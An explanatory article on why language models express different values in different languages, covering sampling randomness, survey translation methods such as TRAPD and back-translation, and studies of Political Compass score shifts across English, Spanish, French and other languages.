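# Translation errors and cultural differences in the values language models express across languages

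## How a model's values are measured in several languages, and why the answers differ

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Most work in dozens of languages, and people ask them questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether to leave a job, what children owe their parents, or whether a tax is fair. Researchers have asked the same model such questions in several languages and found that the answers often differ, which raises the separate questions of why they differ and whether they should.

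In survey research, an item is one question or statement together with its answer options. One item in the European Values Study's *Master Questionnaire* (2018) is the statement "Work is a duty towards society", with five options from "agree strongly" through "neither agree nor disagree" to "disagree strongly". *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) uses this item in a diagram of a hypothetical model that answers "Agree" to the English sentence and "Stimme nicht zu" (disagree) to the German one, "Arbeit ist eine Pflicht gegenüber der Gesellschaft". The diagram illustrates a model that behaves like several monolingual models in one, as opposed to a polyglot with the same view in every language. In the paper's own experiment with eight European languages, answers to this item were only moderately sensitive to language.

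### How a prompt becomes an answer

Software splits the prompt, which is the text a user sends to a model, into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, as the researcher's guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes. The model's reply to a survey is generated this way rather than looked up, and the probabilities depend on the wording, the list of options and the language.

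A model usually picks each token partly by chance, so the same prompt can yield different answers. Suppose a model has a 70% probability of answering "agree" and a 30% probability of answering "disagree" in both English and German. A researcher who runs the item once in each language will get different answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even though the language has no effect.

A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are. At 0.5 the software squares them and rescales them to add up to 100%, which turns 70 and 30 into about 84 and 16, and the false contradiction then turns up about 26% of the time. At 0 the software always takes the most likely token, which removes contradictions caused by chance. But a model that gives "agree" a 52% probability in English and 48% in German will then contradict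 itself on every run, and a reader who sees only the answers cannot tell this near-tie from a firm change of view. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also points out that even a temperature of 0 does not guarantee repeatable answers from the commercial services through which most researchers reach these models.

The usual remedy is to ask each question many times and report how often the model gives each answer. The number of repeats needed depends on the model. *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine judgements, measured how much answers varied across repeated runs at temperature 1. The variation for GPT-5.2 was 72% of that among human participants, and for Claude Opus it was 10%. A model that answers one prompt consistently can still change its answer when the prompt is presented differently. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) lists studies in which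 the order of the options, their labels or the layout of the prompt changed the answer. Repeating one fixed prompt can't detect these effects.

### Three ways of measuring

Researchers can observe a model's expressed values, which are the value judgements that appear in its output. The term does not imply that the model holds these values as a person would. Researchers usually measure them in one of three ways.

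One way to measure a model's values is to borrow items from surveys of people. Researchers often use the World Values Survey, which shares about half its questions with the European Values Study. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), its latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each. The organisers translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of a country's population speaks as a first language, which makes more than 50 translations. The survey therefore gives researchers ready-made wordings and a reference population, the people whose answers are compared with the model's. For example, the World Values Survey's *Work is a duty towards society* (2023) reports that of 1,528 people in Germany, 18.1% agreed strongly with that statement, 55.8% agreed, 10% neither agreed nor disagreed,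 and 15% disagreed to some degree.

A model's percentages differ in kind from these, because a model that disagrees 15% of the time is one program producing one word at that rate, whereas the 15% of Germans who disagree are individual people with their own reasons. Labat and colleagues note that studies matching the two take for granted that they are comparable.

Political questionnaires combine answers to many items into a position. The best known, the Political Compass, has 62 statements and places a respondent on an economic axis and a social one. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave it to five models in English, Spanish and French. They sent every statement in a separate request, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones, and repeated the whole questionnaire four times. Switching from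 English to Spanish or French reversed the order of the two models in four or five of the ten possible pairs, depending on the language and the axis. Some pairs had close scores to begin with, so not every reversal means much. The three economists treat their scores as placements that hold for one language and one questionnaire, and do not infer that a model has an underlying political outlook. The size of the measured language effect also depends a good deal on the study and the questionnaire used. They cite a study by Weeber and colleagues in which 239 statements from voting advice websites, in five Western European languages, produced almost no overall difference.

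Instead of giving the model a questionnaire, researchers can label any values it expresses in real conversations, for example when a user wants to quit work and travel for a year. A second model reads each conversation and marks which values from a fixed list appear in the replies. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) uses this method on some 310,000 conversations in 20 languages. This method comes closest to measuring what users receive, but Hindi speakers and Russian speakers may bring different problems, and the analyst has to correct for that with statistics. The labelling model may also understand one language better than another.

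### Where a difference can come from

At least four things could explain why the model in the earlier example agrees in English but disagrees in German, and more than one may apply.

The answers may differ because of the translation. Two versions of an item have translation equivalence when they have the same meaning and strength, and a translation can fall short of this without containing an outright mistake. At least two German wordings of this item are in circulation. The German description of the joint EVS/WVS dataset calls work a *Pflicht*, while the Austrian version of the European Values Study's *Master Questionnaire* (2008) calls it a *Verpflichtung*. Either word can translate "duty", but *Pflicht* is closer to moral duty, and a *Verpflichtung* can also be a commitment someone has entered into. If a model rejected one German wording and accepted the other, a difference between its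 German and English answers would be evidence about the choice of noun, and hardly any evidence about German in general.

Answers may also differ between languages because the model's answer is unstable. Chance alone can produce a difference, as the 70–30 case shows. Format can too. A researcher who lists "agree" first in English and last in German has changed both the language and the order of the options. The model may also understand the sentence less well in a language that is scarce in its training text.

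A less visible possibility is that a faithfully translated item measures different things in different languages. Survey researchers call the attribute behind a set of items the construct, here something like a work ethic. Suppose, as an invented example, that English texts about a duty to work mostly discuss contributing to the community, while German ones mostly discuss whether the state should cut benefits for the unemployed. The item would then measure a work ethic in English and a view of welfare policy in German. Even if the model's answers were steady within each language, comparing them would be worthless.

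If these explanations are ruled out, the model does express a different value in German. Better measurement will not settle whether this behaviour is right, because that depends on what a model should do. In the example, the German answer agrees with 15% of Germans and disagrees with 74%. That looks bad if a model should express the majority view among people who use the language. Someone who thinks a model should give everyone the same answer would object to the mismatch with English, whatever Germans believe. Someone else might say that it should set out the arguments and not take sides in any language.

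### Language, country and culture

Discussions of these results easily confuse "in German" with "for Germans". Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) warn against this in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, using the example of a medical question in Spanish. It may come from a physician in Madrid, a community health worker in rural Oaxaca, in southern Mexico, or a patient in Buenos Aires. These people share most of a language but differ in clinical norms, beliefs about health and available resources. Language is still the usual stand-in for culture because every prompt has a language, while few include any information about where the user lives.

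The item about work shows that language can be a poor stand-in for a country's values. King's College London's *What the world thinks about work* (2023), which compares 24 countries, found that 59% of people in Spain and 69% in Mexico agree that work is a duty towards society. The gap can be larger between English-speaking countries. Users in London and Lagos may type the same English sentence, but agreement is 60% in the United Kingdom and 90% in Nigeria. That 30-point gap is about twice the gap between the United Kingdom and Germany, where 74% agree.

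The Nigerian figure needs some care because it describes the whole country, not Lagos specifically, and most respondents do not speak English at home. The World Values Survey's *Language at home* (2024) puts English at 10.5% of respondents, behind Hausa (33.7%), Yoruba (24%) and Igbo (11.5%). The World Values Survey also had Nigerian questionnaires in those three languages, so the 90% mixes answers to several wordings. But in another Nigerian survey, of 1,600 people, interviewers held 49.9% of the interviews mainly in English, according to the World Bank's *Language of interview*. Many Nigerians who speak Hausa or Yoruba with their families may well write to a chatbot in English, and their prompts will not show which language they speak at home.

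Answers to a values question can vary within a country and change over time. The European Values Study reports that believers and non-believers differ on this item. According to King's College London, agreement in Great Britain rose from 49% in 1999 to 67% in 2018, then fell to 59% in 2022, although the language had not changed.

Switzerland is the reverse case, with four national languages in one country. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put the questions from Swiss popular votes to eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, and a Mistral model did so on only 50%. The Mistral model answered yes to 17% of the questions in German and 82% in Romansh. Poor command of Romansh seems a likelier explanation than cultural difference, though these figures alone cannot prove it. Switzerland's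 language regions do sometimes vote differently, but the model refused 42% of the Romansh questions, and counting each refusal as a no would lower the 82% to about 48%.

### Why the verdict matters

The right response to a difference between languages depends on its cause. If *Pflicht* is the wrong word, someone should correct the German sentence and leave the model unchanged. If the model's answer is random, the researcher needs more runs and more formats before drawing conclusions about values. If the model does express a different value in German, its developer could train it to answer as it does in English, but that makes English the standard. The figures for the UK and Nigeria show that choosing "the English answer" already means choosing among cultures.

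In medicine, evaluators have treated legitimate variation as error. Bui and colleagues describe a study by Dey and colleagues of a chatbot that gives women in India advice on sexual and reproductive health in local languages. The chatbot lost points on HealthBench, a test whose scoring rules reflect Western clinical norms, because its dietary advice did not match a list of fish sold in the United States and its breastfeeding advice left out American federal law. Training the chatbot to raise that score would make it worse for the women who use it.

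The opposite mistake, excusing a defect as a cultural difference, may be harder to catch. Somebody who uses a model only in German never sees what it tells people in English or French. Levy Yeyati and colleagues argue that because such users do not know a difference exists, they cannot protest against it or switch to another product. Developers can compare a model's answers across languages, but they do not yet know how to judge the differences they find. Anthropic calls its measurements a first step towards deciding which differences are reasonable and which it should address in training, and says it is not yet sure how much of the variation is desirable.

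## What it takes to ask the same question in two languages

A difference between a model's English and German answers is evidence about values only if the question means the same thing in both languages. Survey researchers worked on this problem for decades before language models were given questionnaires. The European Social Survey (ESS), which measures attitudes across Europe every two years, writes its questions in British English and has a team in each country translate them. *ESS Round 11 Translation Guidelines* (Dorer, 2022) sets out the rules for these teams and illustrates them with real items that went wrong.

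### How a translation can fail

Translation equivalence, the match in meaning and strength between two versions of a question, also depends on whether the things the question mentions exist in both countries and play much the same role in each.

Some translation errors are slips, as when one national team wrote "healthy" where the English had "wealthy" and other countries that shared the language copied the mistake. Others are harder to see. In the European Values Study, Spain's scores on an item about loyalty did not fit its other results, and the Spanish word turned out to suggest sexual faithfulness as well. Dorer, who takes this case from van de Vijver and Poortinga, does not say how large the deviation was. A translator can also change whom a question is about. The European Social Survey asks how safe respondents feel, or would feel, walking alone in their area after dark, but one country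 asked how safe the neighbourhood is. The answers can differ, because a strong young man may feel safe in a neighbourhood he considers dangerous.

A translation can preserve a word's general meaning but not its strength. Dorer mentions languages in which translators can hardly distinguish "extremely" from "very". On a scale of importance from 0 to 10, someone who finds a matter very important may well choose 10 if the top is labelled "very important", but 8 if it is labelled "extremely important".

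A question can also be translated exactly and still not serve the same function in another country. The European Social Survey asks whether people have worn or displayed a campaign badge or sticker in the past year. One country's team pointed out that its citizens use other political symbols. An exact translation would have made them look less politically active than they are, so the survey's central team told the country's team to name the symbols usual there, such as flags or scarves.

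Sometimes an answer option refers to something that doesn't exist in a country. The options in one item about what the respondent has been doing in the past week include "community or military service", meaning compulsory service. In a country without such service, the survey's organisers let the team drop the option.

A question that meets all these conditions can still be more awkward to answer in one country than in another. *Exploring the Potential Role of Generative AI in the TRAPD Procedure* (Metheney and Yehle, 2024) gives the example of asking people in China how many people live in their household. The words are easy to translate, but after decades of the one-child policy, some respondents may hesitate to answer or report a household of three because that was the officially expected size.

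### Keeping the question or adapting it

The European Social Survey follows a rule called "ask the same question", under which every country gets a translation of one source questionnaire. Translators are supposed to reproduce any weakness in an English question, because a better question in one country would no longer be comparable with the others. The rule applies to meaning, not individual words. For example, English "employees" needs two words in one of the survey's languages because the obvious single word covers only office staff.

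Adapting an item means deliberately changing its content, such as replacing badges with scarves. National teams must record the change and get approval from the survey's headquarters or its translation group at GESIS, a German social science institute. Some adaptations are built into the source text, where "[country]" marks each place a team should insert its country's name. Ireland and the United Kingdom also adapt some items, although neither has to translate anything.

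When a translated question no longer matches the original, the usual reason is a well-meant addition. An item on religious services excludes "special occasions such as weddings and funerals", and at least one country added christenings. Another country added a list of income sources to a question about household income, including rent, investments, child benefit and housing benefit. The list probably helped people remember income they would otherwise have left out, which would make that country's households look richer than those in countries without the list.

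Adapting an item can also introduce error. Anyone who replaces a badge with a scarf assumes that wearing one takes about as much political commitment as wearing the other. If scarves are more common, or people wear them for warmth, the adapted item will overstate political activity where the literal one understated it. Choosing between the two versions requires local knowledge that the wording does not supply.

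Old translations also tend to stay in use. To keep results comparable over time, the European Social Survey tells countries to correct only real mistakes in items they have used before, and asks for evidence that a change would help. There are exceptions when social change makes a word outdated. The German General Social Survey once used *Gastarbeiter* (guest workers) for immigrants, but that word no longer fits the people who come to Germany. So when researchers use a survey's official wording to question a model, it may not be the wording a translator would choose today.

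### Translation by a team

The European Social Survey's translation procedure is called TRAPD, after its five parts: translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation. The European Values Study's *The TRAPD method for survey translation* describes the same procedure for that study's 2017 questionnaire, and the University of Michigan's Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines recommend it, using the European Social Survey as their model.

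At least two translators begin by independently translating the English questionnaire into their mother tongue. Dorer wants at least one of them to be an experienced professional, and all of them to live in the country being surveyed. Teams always work from the English, so a Catalan team does not translate the Spanish version. The designers explain what they meant in notes in the source questionnaire. For example, people in some cultures equate a household with a family, so the designers add a note that the question is about a shared dwelling. Countries that share a language may divide the questionnaire between translators in alternating blocks of four or five questions, so that nobody translates a whole topic alone.

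The translators then meet a reviewer who knows both languages and understands questionnaire design. They discuss every new item, even those on which the drafts agree, because two people can make the same poor choice. Dorer estimates that a thorough discussion covers four or five items an hour, so 60 new items would take 12 to 15 hours.

If the group cannot agree on a wording, an adjudicator decides. The adjudicator is often the survey's national coordinator and may also act as reviewer. The European Social Survey adds two outside checks at this point. Linguists at the company cApStAn compare a sample of the new items with the English, and a team at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona looks for technical errors such as a missing instruction or a changed layout. The country's team makes the final decision on cApStAn's suggestions.

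Pretesting means trying the questionnaire on people in the country before the real interviews begin. Any item that causes problems goes through another round of review. The International Test Commission, which publishes guidelines for adapting psychological and educational tests, also asks developers for statistical evidence that scores are comparable across languages, which is separate from judging the text.

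From the first draft on, translators write down their doubts and rejected alternatives, and the team records every deviation it could not avoid. Someone who later finds an odd result can then check whether the wording behind it was a choice or an oversight. Countries that share a language consult each other and record where their versions differ, but they do not have to agree on one text, so two different German wordings of an item can both be careful translations.

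This work takes money and people. *Translating best practice into real practice* describes an attempt to follow TRAPD in translating an English sexual health survey into four Asian languages. The project could not pay reviewers, which made it hard to find several for each language. The team still found that the method exposed errors and nuances, but noted that there is little data on how much TRAPD improves the final questionnaire. The case for it rests mainly on the mistakes that teams catch, and few studies have compared it with other methods.

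### What back-translation misses

Back-translation is an older and cheaper check. A second translator, who has not seen the original, puts the translation back into English, and the researcher compares the two English texts. The method appeals to researchers who cannot read the target language.

It would have caught "healthy" for "wealthy". It would also catch other mistakes that national teams have made, such as leaving out "average" in a question about television on an average weekday, or writing "waiting for a job" where the English had "wanting a job".

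Back-translation is much weaker at catching translations that follow the English too closely. One European Social Survey item asked whether people had ever misused or altered "a card or document" to claim something they were not entitled to. The designers meant identity cards and similar documents. Some teams wrote *Karte* or *caart*, which independent assessors said made no sense in that context. But *Karte* translates back into English as "card", so the two English texts match and the check misses the error. It would probably have missed the problem with the Spanish word for loyalty too.

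A good translation can also look wrong when it is translated back into the original language. The survey asks how often people "meet socially" with friends, relatives or colleagues. A literal German version could suggest a reception or a ball, so translators in some countries wrote "on a private basis" or "outside of your work time" instead. A back-translation would show a discrepancy even though the translator had solved the problem. A researcher who insists that the back-translation match the original perfectly will push translators towards the literal version.

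Dorer considers team translation better than back-translation and no more expensive. The European Social Survey still uses back-translation as a record. When a national team cannot reproduce an English answer scale in its language, it supplies a literal English translation of the scale it used, so that analysts who do not know the language can see the difference.

### Answer labels

Answer options need separate attention because the same few labels are often used for dozens of questions. A mistake in translating one label affects all of those questions in the same direction.

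A slightly milder translation of an answer label could make two countries with the same opinions appear to differ. In an invented example, opinions in both countries follow the same bell curve, and people choose "strongly agree" when their agreement is at least one standard deviation above the average. About 16% of respondents will choose it. If the label is a little milder in the second language, so that people choose it from 0.7 standard deviations, about 24% will. The countries then differ by eight percentage points, and a researcher could not tell from the answers alone that the label caused the difference.

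For this reason, Dorer tells translators to match a label's intensity, not its dictionary form. "Extremely" marks the end of a scale, so a word that means "completely" or "absolutely" may work, but one that means "very" will not. English can put "extremely" before both "good" and "bad". A language with no adverb that fits both may need "completely good" at one end and "extremely bad" at the other, and the two ends may then no longer be equally far from the middle.

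Translating "bad" as "not good" turns a scale with two opposite ends into one that measures only how much goodness there is. Dorer allows this substitution only as a last resort. Agreement scales can have the same problem. German questionnaires often use *stimme nicht zu* for "disagree", but it literally means "do not agree", which someone without an opinion could also say. *Lehne ab*, "reject", is further from the middle.

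The wording of the middle option varies too, even within German. In Sorato and Zavala-Rojas (2025), *Evaluating the Feasibility of Using ChatGPT for Cross-cultural Survey Translation*, a human team translated "neither agree nor disagree" as *stimme weder zu noch nicht zu*. A language model usually produced either *weder noch* ("neither nor") or *weder zustimmen noch ablehnen* ("neither agree nor reject"), both of which had appeared in earlier European questionnaires. None of the three is clearly wrong, but they could attract different numbers of undecided people.

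### Giving bilinguals one version or the other

Experts who compare two versions of a questionnaire can only predict how people will answer them. The strongest test with human respondents is to give people who are fluent in both languages one version each, chosen at random. The two groups are then alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so if they answer differently, the language version is the cause. Comparing Germans with Britons cannot isolate this effect, because the two populations may really disagree.

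The test needs about 360 bilinguals for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the eight-point gap in the example above. Recruiting that many would be hard for many language pairs, and a small experiment that finds no difference is weak evidence that the versions are equivalent.

A harder problem is that bilinguals may answer differently in each language even when the translation is accurate. In a Canadian experiment published in 2002, Michael Ross, Elaine Xun and Anne Wilson randomly assigned Chinese-born students to answer in Chinese or English. Those who answered in Chinese described themselves more often as members of groups, scored lower on a self-esteem scale and agreed more with Chinese cultural views. The psychologists concluded that each language brings a different cultural identity to mind.

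Faulty translation could explain part of this. If the Chinese items on self-esteem were worded slightly more strongly, people would agree with them less, whatever identity they had in mind. The self-descriptions are more convincing because the students wrote them in their own words, with no answer labels to mistranslate. But with an ordinary questionnaire, we can't tell whether a difference between the two groups comes from the translation or the language itself.

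Bilinguals may also fail to notice a bad translation. Someone who knows English can guess the intended meaning of *Karte* in a question about misused documents, while a German who speaks no English is puzzled. Two groups of bilinguals could therefore give the same answers to two versions of a question that monolinguals would not understand equally well.

One way around the first difficulty is to keep the language constant and vary only the translation. For *Comparing ChatGPT-4 and Human Translation of an Outcome Questionnaire*, Sørensen, Gram-Hanssen and colleagues (2025) had a questionnaire for hernia patients translated into Danish twice, once by people who used back-translation and once by ChatGPT-4. Twenty patients then rated both versions without knowing which was which. Since both versions were in Danish, a switch of cultural identity could not explain a preference. However, the patients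 rated how readable and understandable the texts were, and a translation can be easy to read and still change what a question means. To find out whether wording changes the answers, researchers have to compare the answers that people or models give to each version.

### Machine translation of questionnaires

Machine translation could make careful questionnaires affordable in more languages. It is also a tempting shortcut for researchers who want to question a model in twenty languages.

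In an early large test, summarised by Sorato and Zavala-Rojas, Kunst and Bierwiaczonek (2023) had Google Translate and GPT-3.5 translate the HEXACO personality questionnaire into 33 languages that already had validated human versions. The machine versions were closest to the human ones in languages related to English. Norwegian judges gave the human translation higher marks, but its lead over GPT-3.5 at a low temperature was not statistically significant. Kunst and Bierwiaczonek also proposed four levels of AI use, depending on the type of language. According to *Use of AI within COA linguistic validation and eCOA migration processes*, these range from a machine's first draft to a full machine translation that people review.

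In *Can machine translation match human expertise?*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google Translate to translate parts of two patient questionnaires into Arabic, Vietnamese, Italian, Hungarian, Malay and Dutch. They found that language models could produce translations good enough to support human translators, but advised against replacing the translators altogether.

Both studies relied at least partly on scores for how closely a machine's text resembles a human one. Such scores are convenient for comparing many languages, but resemblance is a poor measure of equivalence. In Sorato and Zavala-Rojas's test, the model's two German labels for "neither agree nor disagree" got low scores because they differed from the human team's choice, although survey organisations had used both before. A translation can also score well when its meaning has changed, since using "very"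 in place of "extremely" changes only one word in a sentence.

Sorato and Zavala-Rojas therefore also looked at individual translations and asked people to choose between them. They chose 26 items from the two big European surveys for their difficulty. A professional translator and a social scientist each translated the items from English into German, then agreed on a final version with a reviewer. GPT-4o mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model, translated the same items with five prompts and six temperature settings, five times each. Temperature made little difference. It helped most to include in the prompt a few items from old questionnaires with their official German translations.

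The model's mistakes were concentrated in the parts specific to surveys. It translated the interviewer instruction "code one only" as *Code nur eine*, which is unidiomatic German. It turned a category of junior office jobs into a half-English phrase and left out the feminine forms of occupations. On the importance scale, it always translated "extremely" as *extrem*, where the human team used *äußerst*. Sorato and Zavala-Rojas count this as an error because *extrem* often suggests something radical or excessive. That seems a little strict, since Germans do say *extrem wichtig* in conversation. Still, this is the kind of question a review meeting is meant to settle, and a back-translation would not have revealed it.

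Five German speakers who knew survey translation then compared the human and model versions without being told which was which. They preferred the model's version for five of the 26 items and unanimously preferred the human version for another five. On the remaining 16, they leaned towards the human version but disagreed. Their overall agreement was 0.18, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Sorato and Zavala-Rojas take the low agreement as a sign that most of the model's translations were close to human quality, but concede that the answers are too mixed for a firm conclusion. Judges with different tastes would have produced a similar figure.

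A team may not need a perfect machine draft if people correct it afterwards. *Using Machine Translation and Post-Editing in the TRAPD Approach* reports four experiments, two in German and two in Russian, in which review meetings worked from material that included a machine translation corrected by a translator. After review, the texts had about as many errors as those from teams that used only human translations. This is encouraging for survey organisations with small budgets, but it does not support giving respondents a machine translation that no one has checked, because the experiments measured quality after people had reviewed the text.

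A model could also warn researchers, before translation begins, about questions that will be hard to translate. Metheney and Yehle gave 282 survey questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and asked for up to five aspects of each that would be difficult to translate. They asked about translation in general, into Spanish for people in Spain, and into Chinese for people in mainland China. Some of the warnings varied sensibly with the target country. Naming China raised the share of questions flagged as sensitive by 33 percentage points, while naming Spain did not raise it.

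But the models were not selective. The prompt allowed up to five warnings per request, and the models gave five every time. About 13% of the 8,460 warnings were too vague or nonsensical to fit any category. When the prompt named no country, about 96% of the questions drew a warning from GPT-3.5 that people might understand a concept differently. Metheney and Yehle also included 20 deliberately faulty questions. These drew on average only 0.24 more kinds of warning than established World Values Survey questions, and about as many as questions from a third survey. The count ignores how serious each problem was, so the faulty questions may have received more serious warnings. Metheney and Yehle did not test whether the warnings were correct.

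The models in all these tests are old, and newer ones would probably avoid phrases like *Code nur eine*. But even with better German, a human or machine translator needs to be told what the survey is meant to measure, because that determines whether "card" means an identity card and whether a scarf is a fair substitute for a badge.

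## How much of the difference comes from the translation

A researcher can find out how much a translation matters by giving a model two versions of a questionnaire in the same language and comparing its answers. Levy Yeyati and colleagues did this in their October 2026 study of the Political Compass, in which models' positions changed between languages. They replaced the official Spanish and French translations, then reworded the statements in all three languages, then switched to another questionnaire.

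### How far the scores moved

The five models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Qwen-2.5 from Alibaba, and Mistral Large. GPT-3.5 came out in 2022, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 in 2024, and even GPT-5.2 is about a year old. For each of the 62 statements, the models had to choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The temperature was 0.5, so answers could vary between the four runs.

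Each answer earns points on an economic or a social axis. The first statement is that economic globalisation, if inevitable, should primarily serve humanity rather than transnational corporations. Agreeing earns 0 points, and disagreeing earns 5 points towards the economic right. The economic score is the sum of the points from the 18 economic statements, divided by 8, plus a constant, and it ranges from −10 (left) to 10 (right). Disagreeing with the globalisation statement instead of agreeing therefore moves a model 0.625 to the right. A single answer counts for less on the social axis, which runs from libertarian to authoritarian, because the divisor there is 19.5.

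GPT-3.5's scores changed the most. Its economic score was 2.125 higher (further right) in Spanish than in English and 4.781 higher in French. Changing about three answers from "agree" to "disagree" would produce a shift as large as the Spanish one. Mistral Large's economic score moved 1.719 to the left in Spanish. GPT-4o's economic score barely changed in Spanish, but its social score moved 1.462 in the libertarian direction. Qwen-2.5's scores changed little in either language.

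Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested whether the shifts depended on a few unusual statements. They recalculated each shift 10,000 times, each time drawing a new set of statements at random from the original ones, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. They treated a shift as robust if at least the middle 90% of the results lay on one side of zero. Of the 30 shifts, covering five models, two axes and three pairs of languages, 13 were robust. These included GPT-3.5's Spanish economic shift, but the middle 95% of its results ranged from 0.2 to 4.5, so its size depends heavily on which statements the questionnaire includes. The five most influential statements accounted for 57% of all the Spanish–English movement on the economic axis.

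The robust shifts are unlikely to be due to chance. The four between Spanish and English were 2.7 to 4.4 times as large as the typical variation between runs. The reversals in the ranking of models are more fragile. Four or five out of ten pairs of models changed order relative to English. But the average distance between two models on the economic axis in English was 0.575, less than the effect of one changed answer to the globalisation statement, so a single badly translated statement could reorder two models that close together.

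### A second translation

Levy Yeyati and colleagues then used DeepL, a machine translation service, to make new Spanish and French versions from the English. In Spanish, 55 of the 62 statements differed from the official text. Twelve of the 13 robust shifts kept their direction and remained robust. The exception, Mistral Large's economic shift in Spanish, shrank from −1.719 to −1.188. Across models, the shifts under the new translations correlated with those under the official ones at 0.94 or higher.

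That correlation is weaker than it looks. Each figure comes from only five models, and GPT-3.5 is far from the rest. Without it, the Spanish–English correlation on the economic axis falls from 0.94 to 0.79. Both sets of shifts also start from the same English scores, so an oddly worded English statement would affect both and make them look alike.

A more direct measure is how far models moved in the published scores when only the Spanish translation changed. On the economic axis they moved 0.51 on average, compared with 0.80 for the switch from English to the official Spanish translation. On the social axis they moved 0.19, compared with 0.86. In French the figures were 0.63 and 1.81 on the economic axis and 0.37 and 2.02 on the social axis, though GPT-3.5 accounts for much of the effect of switching to French. Some of this movement is chance, because scores also vary between runs. On the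 economic axis in Spanish, the choice of translator mattered more than half as much as the choice of language. On the social axis it mattered about a fifth as much in both languages, so there is much better evidence on that axis for a difference that doesn't come from one translator's wording.

The researchers also checked the official Spanish statements for changes in meaning before they looked at any answers. They flagged ten, which contributed 17% of the Spanish–English movement on the economic axis and 22% on the social axis. Removing them did not reverse any robust shift. But they make up 16% of the questionnaire, so they contributed roughly as much as any ten statements would. Differences that people notice in a translation may have little effect on a model's answers. The audit may also have missed the differences that do have an effect, since the flagged statements overlapped only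 partly with the most influential ones, some of which also differ in substance between English and Spanish.

If a shift in answers remains after retranslation, the official translator's choice of words can't be the only cause. Translation may still be responsible, because two translations of the same English text may change the meaning of a concept in the same way. For example, one Political Compass statement says that charity is a better way than social security to help people in real need. In British English, "social security" means welfare benefits. A human translator and DeepL might both write *seguridad social*, which in Spain suggests state pensions and public health care, so the two Spanish versions would match each other but differ in meaning from the English.

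An earlier version of the study, *Same Model, Different Politics?* (April 2026), had a weaker argument against a translation effect because it had no second translation. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri found shifts in French as well as Spanish and took this as a sign that translation was not responsible. But the French translator could have made other mistakes, so the French result only shows that the Spanish text is not the sole source of differences between languages.

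### Rewording the statements

For the next test, Levy Yeyati and colleagues reworded the English, Spanish and French statements by using DeepL to translate them into German and back. This left the researchers little room to choose phrasings that suited them. The translation changed 53 of the 62 English statements and even more of the Spanish and French ones.

The table gives each model's economic score in Spanish minus its score in English. A positive number means the model scored further right in Spanish.

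| Model | Official Spanish | DeepL Spanish | Both languages reworded through German |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.125 | +2.656 | −0.031 |
| GPT-4o | −0.062 | −0.625 | −1.906 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.094 | +0.250 | −1.031 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.000 | +0.594 | −1.469 |
| Mistral Large | −1.719 | −1.188 | −1.562 |

After the rewording, GPT-3.5's large Spanish shift disappeared, while three models that had hardly moved now shifted clearly to the left. The simplest explanation for GPT-3.5's result is a change in its English score, rather than the Spanish wording. Its French–English gap shrank from 4.781 to 2.594, almost the same amount as its Spanish–English gap, while the gap between Spanish and French barely changed, from −2.656 to −2.625. Four of the five models became more right-wing in English, by between 0.906 and 2.469, which is more than most of them had moved when the language changed from English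 to Spanish.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions, so they do not attribute the change in English to wording alone. If wording is the cause, the models may be so sensitive to phrasing that harmless changes shift their scores by a point or two. Or translating the statements into German and back may have changed the meaning of some of them.

Translating a statement into another language and back can easily change its meaning. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, describe a maths problem in which every second glass costs 60% of the price. The German version had *jedes weitere Glas*, which comes back into English as "each additional glass". The sentence is still fluent, but the problem has a different answer. If a statement about taxes or trade unions changed in a similar way, the reworded version would no longer be a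 paraphrase, and the model would be right to answer it differently.

The rewording test therefore sets a high upper limit on how much phrasing matters. The shifts in French held up better than those in Spanish. In French, GPT-3.5 stayed to the right and on the more authoritarian side, and GPT-4o and Mistral Large remained more libertarian than in English.

The last test replaced the Political Compass with the Political Coordinates Test from the website IDRlabs. Answers again differed between languages, but in a different pattern. GPT-3.5 no longer shifted to the right in Spanish, and GPT-5.2 and Qwen-2.5 shifted to the left. Of the models that shifted to the left in Spanish on this test, only Mistral Large had also done so on the official Political Compass. Some of the change may come from scoring, because IDRlabs publishes no scoring weights comparable to those of the Political Compass,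 and the researchers had to devise their own in the April version of the study. Still, if Spanish made a model more right-wing in general, the shift should also appear on a second political test. The data support the narrower claim that scores from different languages are not interchangeable.

### Official translations in fourteen languages

A study with more languages is less affected by any one translator's mistakes. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models the official Political Compass test in 14 languages, including English, French, Turkish, Slovenian and Persian. For the largest Aya Expanse model, economic scores differed significantly in 44 of the 91 language pairs and social scores in 53. For the smallest Qwen model, the counts were 13 and 16. One poor translation is unlikely to explain all of these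 differences, but any single result, such as Turkish scores being less left-wing than English ones, could still come from the Turkish translation.

The study's paraphrases do not guard against errors in translating the statements. Gurgurov and colleagues worded the instruction around each statement in 11 ways, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "Give your verdict on the following proposition", and had software translate these, but they kept the statement the same. The significance tests then compared the 11 scores in one language with the 11 in another. If the Turkish version of a statement is too strong, it affects all 11 Turkish scores, and the error will appear in the tests as a reliable difference between Turkish and English.

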